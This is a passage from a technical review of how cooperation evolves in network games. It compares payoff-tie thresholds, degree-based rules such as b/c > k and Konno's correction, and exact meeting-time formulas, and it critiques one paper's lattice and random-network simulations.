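| Hauert and Szabó | 0.1 | cooperators | c/b = 0.0211 | 0 and 1/4 |
| Hauert and Szabó | 0.1 | defectors | c/b = −0.0688 | −1/4 and 0 |
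| Villegas and Meloni | 1 | cooperators | S = 0.03754 | 0.02 and 0.05 |

The negative c/b in the fifth row means that cooperators benefit directly from cooperating. Defectors can survive even then, because withholding help hurts their neighbours more than it hurts the defectors themselves.

Menon, Sasidevan and Sinha (2018), in *Emergence of Cooperation as a Non-equilibrium Transition in Noisy Spatial Games*, kept the temptation fixed and varied only the noise. For each population size and noise level, they ran 1,000 simulations and multiplied the variance of the final share of cooperators by the number of players, N. This quantity peaks at the noise level where the runs disagree most. The peak shifts as the population grows, so they fitted

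θ_c(N) = θ_c(∞) + a·N^(−1/ν)

to populations of between 48 × 48 and 128 × 128 players, where a and ν are constants, and read off the value for an infinite population. For lattices, they used the width in place of N.

On a lattice with eight neighbours per player, T = 0.94 gave a direct switch between full cooperation and full defection as noise increased. The range of noise over which the switch happened roughly halved each time the lattice doubled in width, as it should for a discontinuous transition. At T = 0.96, cooperators and defectors coexisted over a range of noise between full cooperation and full defection. The list of ties cannot explain this difference, because no candidate value of T lies between 7/8 and 1, so in each comparison the same player earns more at both temptations.

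### What happens as noise disappears

Thresholds approach ties as noise approaches zero. In *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki measured the highest temptation at which cooperators survived on lattices where every player had four neighbours. On the square lattice, this temptation peaked near a noise level of θ = 0.32 and fell to 1 as θ approached either zero or infinity. On the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that share corners, it fell steadily from 3/2 as noise increased. The zero-noise limits, 1 and 3/2, are both ties, but none of the temptations between them are.

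In *Cooperation in noisy case*, Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki repeated the test on random networks with degree 4. When the network had no triangles, cooperators tolerated the most temptation at a noise level near θ = 0.37. On a network of randomly connected triangles, they tolerated the most at low noise, partly because of the tie at 3/2.

Suppose three cooperators form a triangle surrounded by defectors, and each also belongs to a second triangle with two defectors. In each second triangle, the cooperator earns 2 and the two defectors earn T each, so one of the defectors soon copies the cooperator. The original cooperator now has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while the remaining defector has two and earns 2T. If T is below 3/2, this defector probably copies the cooperator too, which completes a second triangle of cooperators.

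The square lattice has no triangles, and a two-by-two block of cooperators there is easier to break up. Each member earns 2 and a defector beside the block earns T, so if T is below 2, the defector may copy the member it touches. The next defector along the same side then touches this new cooperator and another member of the block, so it earns 2T. That member still earns 2, so it may copy the defector whenever T is above 1. This helps explain why the threshold on the square lattice falls to the tie at T = 1 as noise disappears.

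### How long to run and how many players to include

If a run is too short, a slow decline can look like a lasting state. Villegas and Meloni started with half the players cooperating and found that, at their threshold, the share of cooperators fell in proportion to t^(−0.45), where t is time. At that rate, the share falls tenfold when t increases about 170-fold. Over the last quarter of a run, it falls by only 12%, which is easy to miss in an average. Doubling the length of the run is a better check, because the share then falls by about 27% at the threshold but stays level if the state is lasting.

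A population that is too small causes the opposite mistake, because chance can wipe out cooperators who would persist in a larger one. In the same simulations, a lattice of width L followed the expected decline only until roughly t = L^1.77, which is about 18,000 steps for a width of 256 and 2.4 million for a width of 4,096. Results from running the smaller lattice for longer would reflect its size more than the threshold.

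Near a threshold, Hauert and Szabó recommend lattices more than 1,000 players wide, with over a million steps for the population to settle and over a million more for measurement. In one step, each player has on average one chance to pass on its behaviour. Much smaller lattices and shorter runs are enough far from a threshold. Vukov and colleagues used between 40,000 and 4 million players and measured for between 10,000 and a million steps, using the largest values only for populations close to extinction.

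Low noise can require even longer runs. At θ = 0.1 and c/b = −0.07, just past the point where defectors should die out, Hauert and Szabó still found about a thousand defectors among 100 million players after more than 10 million steps. Each wandered through the lattice as lone defectors do without noise, and rarely disappeared except by meeting another defector. The simulation was feasible only because the program tracked the few defectors and their neighbours instead of the whole lattice.

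High noise can also be misleading, because players then copy each other almost regardless of payoffs. Neither behaviour has much of an advantage, so both take a long time to disappear. Menon and colleagues found populations of 128 × 128 players that were still mixed after 10,000 steps at high noise, even though they were heading for full cooperation or full defection. On a map of temptation against noise, the region where this happened had blurred edges, unlike the sharply bounded region of lasting coexistence.

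Comparing several population sizes also helps, because the lifetime of a lasting mixture grows very quickly with the number of players. Villegas and Meloni calculated that, at the threshold in a population where everyone can meet everyone, the lifetime grows only as the square root of the number of players, so a hundred times as many players keep both behaviours for only ten times as long. Zhuk and colleagues used 600 players and Khalil and colleagues used 1,000. These populations are large enough to test payoff ties, which don't depend on population size, but too small to locate a phase transition precisely.

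## Estimating one threshold from average degrees

A list of candidate values is most useful when players reliably copy whoever earns more. When payoffs hardly affect copying, no single tie matters, and cooperation depends on small advantages averaged over the whole network. Several researchers have used averages to derive one threshold instead of a list. Their rules use at most two numbers from the degree distribution: the mean degree, k, and the mean neighbour degree, k_nn, which is the average degree of the player at the end of a random link.

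### The benefit must exceed the number of neighbours

The best-known rule comes from *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006). Its model uses the donation game with death-birth replacement, in which a random player dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place. Selection is weak, so payoffs only slightly affect a neighbour's chance of winning.

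Each run starts with one cooperator in a random position among defectors and ends when everyone behaves alike. If payoffs had no effect, the cooperator's behaviour would take over with probability 1/N, where N is the number of players. Selection favours cooperation if the probability is higher than that. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that on a large network where everyone has degree k, this happens when

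b/c > k

The reason is that a cooperator and a defector competing for an empty place are two steps apart, since both are neighbours of the player who died. Both received the same from that player, so only their other k − 1 neighbours can give one of them an advantage. Copying makes neighbours more likely to share a strategy, and under weak selection the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. The cooperator gains b from that extra neighbour but loses c for each of its k neighbours, so it has the higher payoff if b is greater than kc.

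This advantage disappears when the two competitors are directly linked. Under birth-death replacement, a player reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. At the border between cooperators and defectors, the cooperator has one more cooperator than the defector among its other neighbours, but the defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same help, but only the cooperator gives up payoff to help others, so no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. The same is true of pairwise comparison under weak selection on networks where every player has the same degree. The rule b/c > k therefore does not apply to most of the simulations used to test candidate lists.

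A small change to death-birth replacement also shifts the threshold. If the chosen player survives and its own behaviour competes with its neighbours' to be the one it uses next, the condition becomes b/c > k + 2.

Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the rule on cycles, lattices, random regular networks, Erdős–Rényi networks and scale-free networks with mean degrees from 2 to 10. They used 100 or 500 players and a million runs for each point. Cooperation needed a b/c somewhat above k, especially in smaller populations and on networks with unequal degrees, so they describe the rule as necessary but not sufficient. Other researchers have since tested the rule with people.

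### Konno's correction for unequal degrees

The players who compete for an empty place are neighbours of the player who died, and neighbours have more links than average. Konno (2010), in *A Condition for Cooperation in a Game on Complex Networks*, repeats the derivation with this in mind. A competing cooperator still has one extra cooperating neighbour, worth b, but it pays c for about k_nn neighbours instead of k. The condition becomes

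b/c > k_nn

Konno assumes no degree correlation, so k_nn equals the mean squared degree divided by the mean degree. In a network where half the players have degree 3 and half have degree 5, the mean degree is 4 and the mean squared degree is 17. Cooperation therefore requires a b/c above 17/4, or 4.25, compared with 4 under the original rule.

The correction grows with the spread of degrees, because k_nn exceeds k by the variance of the degrees divided by k. On an Erdős–Rényi network, the correction is about 1 because the variance is about equal to the mean. On scale-free networks with the heaviest tails, k_nn keeps growing as the number of players grows, so Konno concludes that cooperation is impossible on an infinite network of this kind but may be possible on a small one.

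Konno's simulations agree with the corrected rule, but they don't test it on networks with very large hubs. The scale-free networks had 600 players and a degree exponent of 7.5, whereas k_nn is infinite for exponents between 2 and 3. Large degrees are much rarer at higher exponents.

### The exact threshold

Both rules rely on approximations. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) derives the exact weak-selection threshold for death-birth replacement on any network. Its main formula averages payoffs, while Konno, like Ohtsuki and colleagues, adds them up.

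The formula depends on how long two random walkers take to meet. At each step, one walker, chosen at random, moves from its current player to a random neighbour. The meeting time of two players is the average number of steps before walkers starting at those players are at the same player.

Walkers retrace the history of copying. Each player copied its behaviour from a neighbour, who copied it from another neighbour, and so on back to the start. If the trails from two players soon meet, both inherited their behaviour from the same recent source. Allen and colleagues show that the meeting time of two players equals the expected time they spend behaving differently.

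To calculate t_n, one picks a player with a probability proportional to its degree and takes n random steps from there. The average meeting time between the first and last players is t_n. The threshold is then

(b/c)* = t2 / (t3 − t1)

The formula compares a cooperator with a competitor two steps away. The cooperator always pays c, and the competitor pays it only while it cooperates too, so the cooperator's extra cost is c × t2. The cooperator's neighbours are one step from it, and the competitor's are three. The cooperator's neighbours therefore spend more time cooperating alongside it, which gives it an extra benefit of b × (t3 − t1). Cooperation has the advantage if the extra benefit exceeds the extra cost.

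*Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (Meng and Masuda, 2022) gives simple formulas for the meeting times when every node has the same degree.

| Meeting time | Any regular network | N = 100, k = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| t1 | N − 1 | 99 |
| t2 | N − 2 | 98 |
| t3 | N + N/k − 3 | 122 |

The threshold for 100 players of degree 4 is therefore 98/(122 − 99), or about 4.26. For 10,000 players it is 4.002, so the simple rule b/c > k is nearly exact in large populations.

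The difference can be large in small populations. With degree 10, the threshold is 12.25 for 100 players and 10.4 for 500, which explains why the simulations by Ohtsuki and colleagues fitted better with more players. If everyone is linked to half the population, t3 equals t1 and no finite benefit is enough for selection to favour cooperation. If they have even more links, the threshold becomes negative and selection favours paying a cost to harm others.

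Population size also complicates Konno's test. One of the Erdős–Rényi networks had 700 players and a mean degree of 14, for which Konno's rule predicts a threshold of 15. A regular network of the same size and degree has a threshold of 14.5, so population size, rather than unequal degrees, could account for about half the gap between the two rules.

Cooperation can remain rare even after payoffs cross the threshold. With 100 players of degree 4, b = 6, c = 1 and a selection strength of 0.01, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over is about 1.2%, compared with 1% if payoffs had no effect. In simulations by Allen and colleagues on four kinds of network, the threshold remained accurate when cooperating reduced a player's fitness by 2.5%.

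### An approximation for large networks

The exact calculation requires one equation for every pair of players, which means about 50 million equations for 10,000 players. Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Block Models*, avoid this by assuming that two walkers who leave the same player take equally long to meet again wherever they start. With averaged payoffs, their approximation can be written as

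(b/c)* ≈ (N·k − 2·k_nn) / (N − 2·k_nn)

For the network with degrees 3 and 5, the approximation gives a threshold of 4.28 with 100 players and about 4.00 with 10,000. To test the approximation, Fotouhi and colleagues generated 10,000 networks from each of ten families, most of them with large hubs. The networks had between 100 and 500 players, few enough to calculate the exact thresholds too. The ratio of the approximate to the exact threshold was close to 1 for most networks.

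As N grows, this threshold approaches k rather than k_nn. With 1,000 players, k = 4 and k_nn = 10, the approximation gives 4.06 and Konno's rule gives 10. The two don't directly contradict each other, because Konno's players add up their payoffs instead of averaging them. But when payoffs are averaged on a large network without degree correlation, the threshold should be near the mean degree.

Allen and colleagues compared exact thresholds with k_nn on 1.3 million random networks. They found k_nn a reasonable guide for many of them, although networks with the same k_nn could have very different thresholds. They used averaged payoffs, so their comparison doesn't show how accurate Konno's rule is for the accumulated payoffs it assumes. Their exact formula for accumulated payoffs would allow a direct test.

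### When degrees alone cannot give the threshold

If everyone has the same degree k, the exact threshold depends only on k and the network size N. A lattice full of short loops therefore has the same threshold as a random regular network of the same size and degree, even though their cooperation curves differ greatly under unconditional imitation.

This holds only for runs that start with a single cooperator or a single defector. Richter (2018), in *Properties of interaction networks, structure coefficients, and benefit-to-cost ratios*, examined regular networks of 8 to 14 players with every possible starting arrangement. With at least two cooperators and two defectors, the condition for cooperation could depend on their starting positions and the network's links. Depending on the network, the same starting arrangement could make cooperation easier or harder than the single-cooperator formula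 predicts.

When degrees are unequal, the threshold depends on how the players are linked, even with a single cooperator. Allen and colleagues point to networks of six players with degrees 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Such players can be linked into one network in two ways, both with three chains attached to a central player. The chains have one, one and three players in the first network, and one, two and two in the second. Solving the equations for the meeting times gives a threshold of about 3.11 for the first and 3.02 for the second. The approximation by Fotouhi and colleagues gives 3 for both, because it uses only the degrees.

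Other networks show much larger effects:

| Network, with many outer players per star | Mean degree | Exact threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One star | about 2 | none |
| Two stars, joined through their centres | about 2 | 2.5 |
| Two stars, joined through an outer player of each | about 2 | 3 |
| Many stars, with every centre linked to every other | about 2 | about 1.5 |

A star has no threshold because a walker on it alternates between the centre and the outside, so three steps lead to the same places as one and t3 equals t1. In a star of five players, both are 2.2. No benefit can make up for the cost, although cooperation should be easy judging by the mean degree of 1.6.

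The network in the last row has a threshold below its mean degree. *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation* (2018) calls such networks "super-promoters of cooperation" and says they are very rare. Allen and colleagues found none among the 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. About 71% of those networks had a positive threshold, which was always above the mean degree. On the rest, selection did not favour cooperation however large the benefit was.

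Meng and Masuda found that removing a single link usually lowered the threshold for cooperation, as the rule b/c > k suggests, and that adding one tended to raise it. The size of the change depended on the link. Their approximate method predicted the best links to remove fairly well but predicted the effect of adding links poorly.

### A threshold for the simplified game

None of these results applies to the simplified game with R = 1 and S = P = 0 under proportional imitation. Devlin and Treloar studied that case in their 2012 paper and looked for the temptation at which half the population cooperates. They found that it lies near

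T = 1 + (k_nn − k) / k_nn

The formula in their papers is T = 1 + (N − V)/N, where V is the mean degree and N is the mean neighbour degree. The fraction is 0 when everyone has the same degree and approaches 1 as the hubs become larger. For the network with degrees 3 and 5, V is 4 and N is 4.25, so cooperation should pass 50% at T = 1 + 0.25/4.25, or about 1.06.

The simulations used networks of 10,000 players with mean degrees of 4, 6 or 8. Each mean degree had seven networks, ranging from one grown by random attachment to a scale-free one. Devlin and Treloar then shuffled the links at random without changing any player's degree, so degree correlation could not affect the results. On average, half the players cooperated at the start. All players accumulated payoffs and updated their strategies simultaneously for 10,000 rounds, and only the last 1,000 rounds counted toward the results. Each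 result is an average over 100 runs.

The values of T − 1 at which half the players cooperated lay close to a straight line when plotted against (k_nn − k)/k_nn (r² = 0.972). The line had a slope of 0.953 and an intercept of 0.044, whereas a perfect match to the formula would have given 1 and 0. On random regular networks, cooperation was almost zero for every T above 1, as the formula predicts.

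The fit is least trustworthy for networks with slightly unequal degrees. The fraction for the network with degrees 3 and 5 is 0.06, while the simulated networks with unequal degrees had values from roughly 0.2 to 0.7. For this network, the fitted line gives T = 1.10 and the formula gives 1.06, so the line's predicted rise above 1 is nearly twice the formula's.

### Where the formula comes from

In *A network criterion for the success of cooperation*, an earlier version of the paper, Devlin and Treloar (2009) derive the formula from a single encounter at the edge of a cluster of cooperators. A defector of degree k faces a cooperator of degree k_nn, and each has d defecting neighbours. The cost of cooperating is T − 1, the payoff a player gives up by not defecting against a cooperator. The benefit to the neighbour is 1.

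The defector receives 1 from each of its k − d cooperating neighbours. The cooperator receives 1 from each of its k_nn − d cooperating neighbours, but Devlin and Treloar subtract a cost of T − 1 for every one of its k_nn links. The two are equal when

k − d = k_nn − d − (T − 1)·k_nn

The number of defecting neighbours cancels, which leaves the formula. The cooperator gets the larger degree because cooperators with few neighbours soon lose to defectors, while those with many tend to survive.

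In the simulations, players compare different payoffs from these. The cooperator earns k_nn − d and the defector earns (k − d)T. With k = 4, k_nn = 5 and d = 1, these are equal at T = 4/3, but the formula gives 1.2. The match with simulations is therefore better evidence for the formula than the derivation is, and the 2012 paper presents similar reasoning only as motivation.

The estimate also need not equal a candidate value, because proportional imitation lets cooperation change between the values at which payoffs tie. Under this rule, players compare themselves only with neighbours, so a cooperator of degree 5 who is compared with a defector has at most four cooperating neighbours. For degrees 3 and 5, the smallest candidate above 1 is therefore 4/3, well above the estimate of 1.06.

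### What degree correlation changes

The formula assumes that players link without regard to degree. Otherwise, the mean neighbour degree depends on whether one averages over links or over players, and only the average over players changes when players rewire their links.

In the network with equal groups of degree 3 and degree 5, starting from a random link always gives 4.25. Starting from a random player gives 4.4 if players of degree 3 link only to players of degree 5, 4.25 if links ignore degree, and 4 if every player links only to others of the same degree. Putting the three random-player values directly into the formula would give predicted temptations of 1.09, 1.06 and 1.

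Devlin and Treloar (2009) extended their approach to such networks in *Cooperation in an evolutionary prisoner's dilemma on networks with degree-degree correlations*. They separately measured the inequality that comes from the degree distribution and the extra inequality that comes from the correlation. Together, the two measures had a strong linear relationship with the average level of cooperation. This result doesn't directly confirm the three temptations above, because the average level of cooperation is a different outcome from the temptation at which cooperation passes 50%.

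### Why unequal degrees hinder cooperation under one rule and help under another

Konno's rule and the Devlin–Treloar formula use the same two averages but give opposite predictions about the effect of hubs. The table compares networks with a mean degree of 4 and no degree correlation. A higher b/c in the third column means cooperation is harder to achieve, while a higher T in the last column means cooperation survives more temptation.

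| Network | k_nn | Konno: b/c must exceed | Devlin and Treloar: half cooperate near T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone has degree 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Half degree 3, half degree 5 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 1.06 |
| Erdős–Rényi | 5 | 5 | 1.20 |
| A network with large hubs | 10 | 10 | 1.60 |

Konno attributes such disagreements to differences in the games. One important difference is how much a cooperator loses to defectors. In the donation game, a cooperating hub gives up c for every neighbour, including those who give nothing back. In the simplified game, S = 0, so the hub loses nothing to defecting neighbours.

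For example, in the simplified game with T = 1.5, a cooperating hub with ten neighbours, four of them cooperators, earns 4. A neighbouring defector with no other cooperating neighbours earns 1.5. The donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, scaled to R = 1, has the same T but S = −0.5, so the hub's six defecting neighbours reduce its payoff by 3, to 1. The defector still earns 1.5, more than the hub. Devlin and Treloar warn that moving S away from zero considerably changes the dynamics.

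Selection strength also matters. Under proportional imitation, a cooperating hub with a high total payoff does not copy its poorer neighbours, while a defecting hub earns less as its neighbours copy it. Under weak selection, players copy almost at random, so a high total payoff barely protects a hub, but the hub's costs still affect the small average advantage that determines the threshold.

The two rules also predict different outcomes. Konno's predicts whether one cooperator among defectors has a better than 1/N chance of taking over. Devlin and Treloar's predicts how many players cooperate after 10,000 rounds in a population that started half cooperative. A network could easily favour one outcome and not the other, because a lone cooperator starts without the support that cooperators in a large group can give each other.

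Both rules use accumulated payoffs, so Konno's differs from the exact threshold of Allen and colleagues, which uses averaged payoffs. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (2019) shows that averaging is equivalent to changing who gives how much. Each cooperator then pays c in total, however many neighbours it has, and a neighbour of degree k_j receives only b/k_j from it. Averaging therefore spares a cooperating hub most of its costs, but it also makes help given to a hub almost worthless.

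A star network shows the second effect. Maciejewski and colleagues point out that a cooperating centre gives each outer player b whether payoffs are accumulated or averaged. A cooperating outer player gives the centre b if payoffs are accumulated, but only b divided by the number of outer players if they are averaged. In the simplified game, hubs lose nothing to defecting neighbours, so averaging removes their high totals without reducing any losses. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* found that when payoffs are averaged, players with few links become much more important for the spread of cooperation.

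Unequal degrees can even help cooperation under weak selection if players don't copy everyone they play with. *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* (2026) uses one network for the game and another for learning. When every learning link was also a game link, more unequal degrees in the learning network lowered the b/c that cooperation needed. Whether unequal degrees help or hinder cooperation therefore depends on which network has them, as well as on the game, the copying rule and the outcome measured.

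### Games that change during play

All these thresholds are for games with fixed payoffs. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends the meeting-time method to games that change as people play, on networks with any degrees. It uses averaged payoffs, weak selection and mainly death-birth replacement.

In the main version of the model, if two linked players both cooperate, the benefit in their next round is b1. Otherwise it is a lower value, b2. The threshold is the lowest b1/c at which selection favours cooperation.

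On a scale-free network, the donation game with a fixed benefit favoured cooperation only when b/c exceeded 9.92. When b1 was higher than b2 by c, the threshold for b1/c fell to 6.84. With c = 1, benefits of 7 after mutual cooperation and 6 otherwise would therefore favour cooperation, although neither would be enough as a fixed benefit. Simulations with ten million runs per point agreed closely with the predicted thresholds.

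The same change had the opposite effect in their Snowdrift game, where both players get the full benefit if at least one cooperates, and two cooperators share the cost. The table gives the thresholds for two networks with very many players: two stars joined through their centres, and a "ceiling fan", which is a single star whose outer players are also linked in pairs.

| Network | Game | Threshold, fixed game | Threshold, changing game (b1 − b2 = c) |
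| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two joined stars | donation | 2.5 | 1.92 |
| Two joined stars | Snowdrift | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Ceiling fan | donation | 8 | 5.6 |
| Ceiling fan | Snowdrift | 1.13 | 1.52 |

Zhang and colleagues explain that in the donation game, the higher benefit strengthens clusters of cooperators. In Snowdrift, a player does best by doing the opposite of their neighbour, and a lone cooperator faces the lower benefit.

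A changing game can also create a threshold where none existed. If everyone is linked to everyone else, no fixed benefit favours cooperation in the donation game. With a changing benefit, the threshold is

b1/c = 1 − N + (N + 1)/3 × (b1 − b2)/c

If b1 exceeds b2 by 3c, this equals 2 for any number of players. Under pairwise comparison, a changing benefit can also make cooperation succeed in the donation game where a fixed benefit cannot.

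Games may also change for reasons unrelated to the players' behaviour. On a star, switching at random between the donation game and Snowdrift gives cooperation a finite threshold, however rarely Snowdrift occurs. Zhang and colleagues approximate a changing game by one fixed game with adjusted payoffs, which they say captures only part of how such games work.

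## Comparing two networks with identical degrees

A list of candidate values and a rule based on average degrees each give the same prediction for any two networks with identical degrees. Segovia-Martin's simulations show how much this can leave out by comparing a lattice with a random regular network, each with 10,000 players of degree 8. Both simulations use the same payoffs, copying rule and random start, so only the arrangement of the links differs.

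Both networks have the same 12 candidate values from T = 1 to T = 2: 1, 8/7, 7/6, 6/5, 5/4, 4/3, 7/5, 3/2, 8/5, 5/3, 7/4 and 2.

### Where cooperation falls

The table groups the simulated temptations by which two candidates they lie between. Each share of cooperators is an average over 1,000 runs.

| Interval | Values of T simulated | Lattice | Random network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 8/7 | 1.05, 1.10 | 0.937 | 0.917 |
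| 8/7 to 7/6 | 1.15 | 0.882 | 0.635 |
| 7/6 to 6/5 | none | | |
| 6/5 to 5/4 | none | | |
| 5/4 to 4/3 | 1.30 | 0.903 | 0.434 |
| 4/3 to 7/5 | 1.35 | 0.873 | 0.207 |
| 7/5 to 3/2 | 1.45 | 0.880 | 0.190 |
| 3/2 to 8/5 | 1.55 | 0.883 | 0.003 |
| 8/5 to 5/3 | 1.65, 1.66 | 0.209 | 0.003 |
| 5/3 to 7/4 | 1.67, 1.68, 1.70 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| 7/4 to 2 | 1.80, 1.85, 1.90, 1.95 | 0.00005 | 0.004 |

When an interval contains several values of T, their published results are identical to the last digit, including the standard deviations and the numbers of clusters. This follows from the argument for flat steps if the program reused the same starting arrangements for every T.

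The other eight simulated temptations are ties. At one of them, T = 1.60 (8/5), lattice cooperation was 0.43, but that value applies only at this exact temptation, which separates levels of 0.88 and 0.21. At a tie, the outcome can depend on which of two equal earners a player copies, and the published rule doesn't specify which.

Segovia-Martin places the lattice's collapse at 5/3, where cooperation drops by 21 percentage points, but the larger drop is 67 points at 8/5. The random network's decline looks gradual but also happens in steps. Cooperation falls sharply at 8/7, 4/3 and 3/2. It falls by another 20 points somewhere between 7/6 and 5/4, where the simulations are too sparse to show which candidate value causes the fall. Above 5/3 the order reverses, and the random network has more than ten times as many cooperators as the lattice.

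### How far one defector spreads

The values 8/7 and 8/5 each arise from only one combination of neighbour counts. In both cases, a cooperator with eight cooperating neighbours earns 8, the same as a defector with seven cooperating neighbours at 8/7 or five at 8/5. The first large fall in cooperation comes at different values on the two networks, and following a lone defector through a population of cooperators shows why.

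The lone defector earns 8T, more than anyone around it, so all eight neighbours copy it. On the random network, these eight new defectors are almost never linked to each other. Each has one defecting neighbour and seven cooperating ones, so it earns 7T. The cooperators next to it also have neighbours further out who earn 8. If T is below 8/7, then 7T is less than 8, so these cooperators keep cooperating and the number of defectors stays at nine. If T is above 8/7, they copy the new defectors. Each defector in the next layer also earns 7T, so defection keeps spreading.

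On the lattice, the eight new defectors and the original one form a three-by-three block. A defector at a corner of the block is linked to three others in it, which leaves five cooperating neighbours and a payoff of 5T. The block can expand only if this payoff exceeds 8, which requires T above 8/5. Defection then spreads outwards from the corners, while defectors in the middle of a long straight edge earn only 3T and convert nobody.

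The temptation at which defection spreads without limit therefore rises from 8/7 to 8/5 because of the links among the defector's neighbours. These values explain where the first large fall in cooperation occurs on each network but not how large it is, because half the players defect at the start of each run and cooperation can also recover.

### How a block of cooperators grows

The second fall on the lattice comes at T = 5/3, when a three-by-three block of cooperators stops growing. It stops because the best-placed defector outside the block earns 3T = 5, as much as the edge cooperator it faces. The block survives up to T = 8/3 because all its outer members also touch the central cooperator, who earns 8.

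The tie at T = 3/2 affects the shape of the growing block. The defector diagonally outside each corner has a cooperating neighbor that earns 3 and two defecting neighbors that each touch two members of the block and earn 2T. If T is below 3/2, this corner defector copies the cooperator, and the block becomes a full five-by-five square in one step. If T is between 3/2 and 5/3, the larger square is at first missing its four corners.

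Segovia-Martin found that every cluster that survived on the lattice when T was above 5/3 was a filled rectangle at least three players wide. The same payoffs explain why. In a strip two players wide, cooperators have at most five cooperating neighbours, so they earn at most 5, which is less than the 3T earned by the defectors alongside. In an L-shaped cluster, the defector in the inner corner has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5T, which is more than any cooperator can earn once T exceeds 8/5.

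### How a star of cooperators grows

The random network has no compact blocks, because two neighbours of the same player are rarely linked. The smallest lasting group there is a star, made up of a cooperator and its eight neighbours, called leaves. Segovia-Martin calls the central player a hub, although every player has the same degree.

Suppose m of the leaves cooperate, so the hub earns m. A leaf that defects earns qT, where q is its number of cooperating neighbours, including the hub. It copies the hub if

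m > qT

provided that no defector next to it earns even more than the hub. The table gives the temptation below which this condition holds.

| Cooperating leaves (m) | Only the hub (q = 1) | One other cooperator (q = 2) | Two others (q = 3) | Three others (q = 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
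| 7 | 7 | 3.5 | 2.33 | 1.75 |

Segovia-Martin derives the same inequality but applies it wrongly. The paper states that when q = 2 and T is at least 1.6, a hub with five cooperating leaves cannot beat the defector. At T = 1.6 the hub earns 5 and the defector earns 3.2, so the hub wins. The hub would lose only if the defector had at least three cooperating neighbours besides the hub and so earned 6.4 or more. The paper also states that stars with up to five cooperating leaves stall at q = 2 when T is between 1.1 and 1.5, but in that range only stars with one or two cooperating leaves stall.

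With q = 2, a hub with three cooperating leaves starts to lose at T = 3/2, where the random network has its last large fall. This comparison may explain the fall, but 3/2 also arises when m = 6 and q = 4, and the published averages aren't enough to distinguish the two cases.

Once a star is complete, its hub earns 8 and each leaf earns 1. An outside defector linked to one leaf earns T. When T is between 1 and 8, the leaves keep cooperating because their hub earns more than the defector, and the defector keeps defecting because it earns more than the leaf. An isolated star therefore neither grows nor shrinks in this range, whereas an isolated block on the lattice grows only while T is below 5/3.

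A star can expand if two of its leaves are linked. Each of those leaves then earns 2, and a defector next to only one of them earns T, so their other neighbours start cooperating when T is below 2. For degree 8, that adds 12 cooperators. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman describe this kind of growth in their own version of the game and estimate the chance of such a link as (k/N) × k(k − 1)/2, which is about 2% for 10,000 players of degree 8. Two separate stars can also expand this way if a leaf of one is linked to a leaf of the other.

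A chain of three cooperators is the smallest cluster that can grow into a complete star. Its middle player earns 2, which beats an isolated defector's payoff whenever T is below 2. At T = 2 they tie, so the chain stops growing. In Segovia-Martin's results, three-player chains are among the common surviving clusters only at T = 2, where they make up 8% of the total.

### Blocked growth or lost stability

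Segovia-Martin argues that cooperation collapses on both networks because clusters fail to form or finish growing, while the toughest finished clusters remain stable. He calls the collapse "kinetic rather than critical". This explanation is well supported for the few cooperators left at high temptation. On the lattice, 226 clusters survived in 1,000 runs when T was between 5/3 and 7/4, but only 50 did when it was between 7/4 and 2. At T = 7/4, a cooperator with seven cooperating neighbours earns the same as a defector with four. Neither occurs in or beside an isolated three-by-three block, so the difference must arise while blocks are forming or while stray cooperators are still nearby.

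The large falls on the lattice are harder to explain this way. At 8/5, defectors at the corners of their own blocks start to earn more than cooperators whose neighbours all cooperate, so cooperators can lose territory they already hold. At 5/3, straight borders of cooperators stop advancing. Segovia-Martin is right that growth is blocked there, but it is blocked because rectangular blocks can no longer grow, an explanation the paper rejects. Roca and colleagues found the same boundary in a wider range of games. A border cooperator earns 5 + 3S and the defector opposite earns 3T, so they tie when T − S = 5/3. Under unconditional imitation, this boundary stayed in place whether a third, a half or two thirds of the players cooperated at the start. If a shortage of initial clusters were the cause, changing that share would probably have moved the boundary.

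The paper also mistakenly treats 5 − 3T, a difference in payoffs, as the speed at which a block's edge advances. Growth would then slow as T approaches 5/3. But players under unconditional imitation copy a neighbour who is ahead by 0.01 as surely as one who is ahead by 2, and a long straight border advances one row per step at any T below 5/3. The results at T = 1.65 and T = 1.66 are identical, even though 5 − 3T falls from 0.05 to 0.02.

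An unfinished star stops growing and loses stability at the same time. If a defecting leaf earns more than the hub, the leaf doesn't copy the hub, and the hub copies the leaf unless one of the hub's cooperating neighbours earns still more. If the hub copies the leaf, the star loses its centre in that step instead of freezing as the paper suggests.

On the random network, the average number of stable clusters per run also rose with temptation, from 0.3 at T = 1.55 to 2.0 at 1.65 and 2.8 at 1.80. This conflicts with the paper's account, in which fewer stars can finish growing when temptation is higher. Higher temptation may eliminate stray cooperators sooner, leaving fewer to raise the payoffs of defectors next to a growing star.

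Whether 100 steps are enough depends on the temptation. All players update at once by a fixed rule, so if nobody switches in one step, nobody ever will. At temptations above 5/3 on the lattice, and above 8/5 in nearly every run on the random network, all the surviving clusters had the same members at the last step as one step earlier, so longer runs would not change those results.

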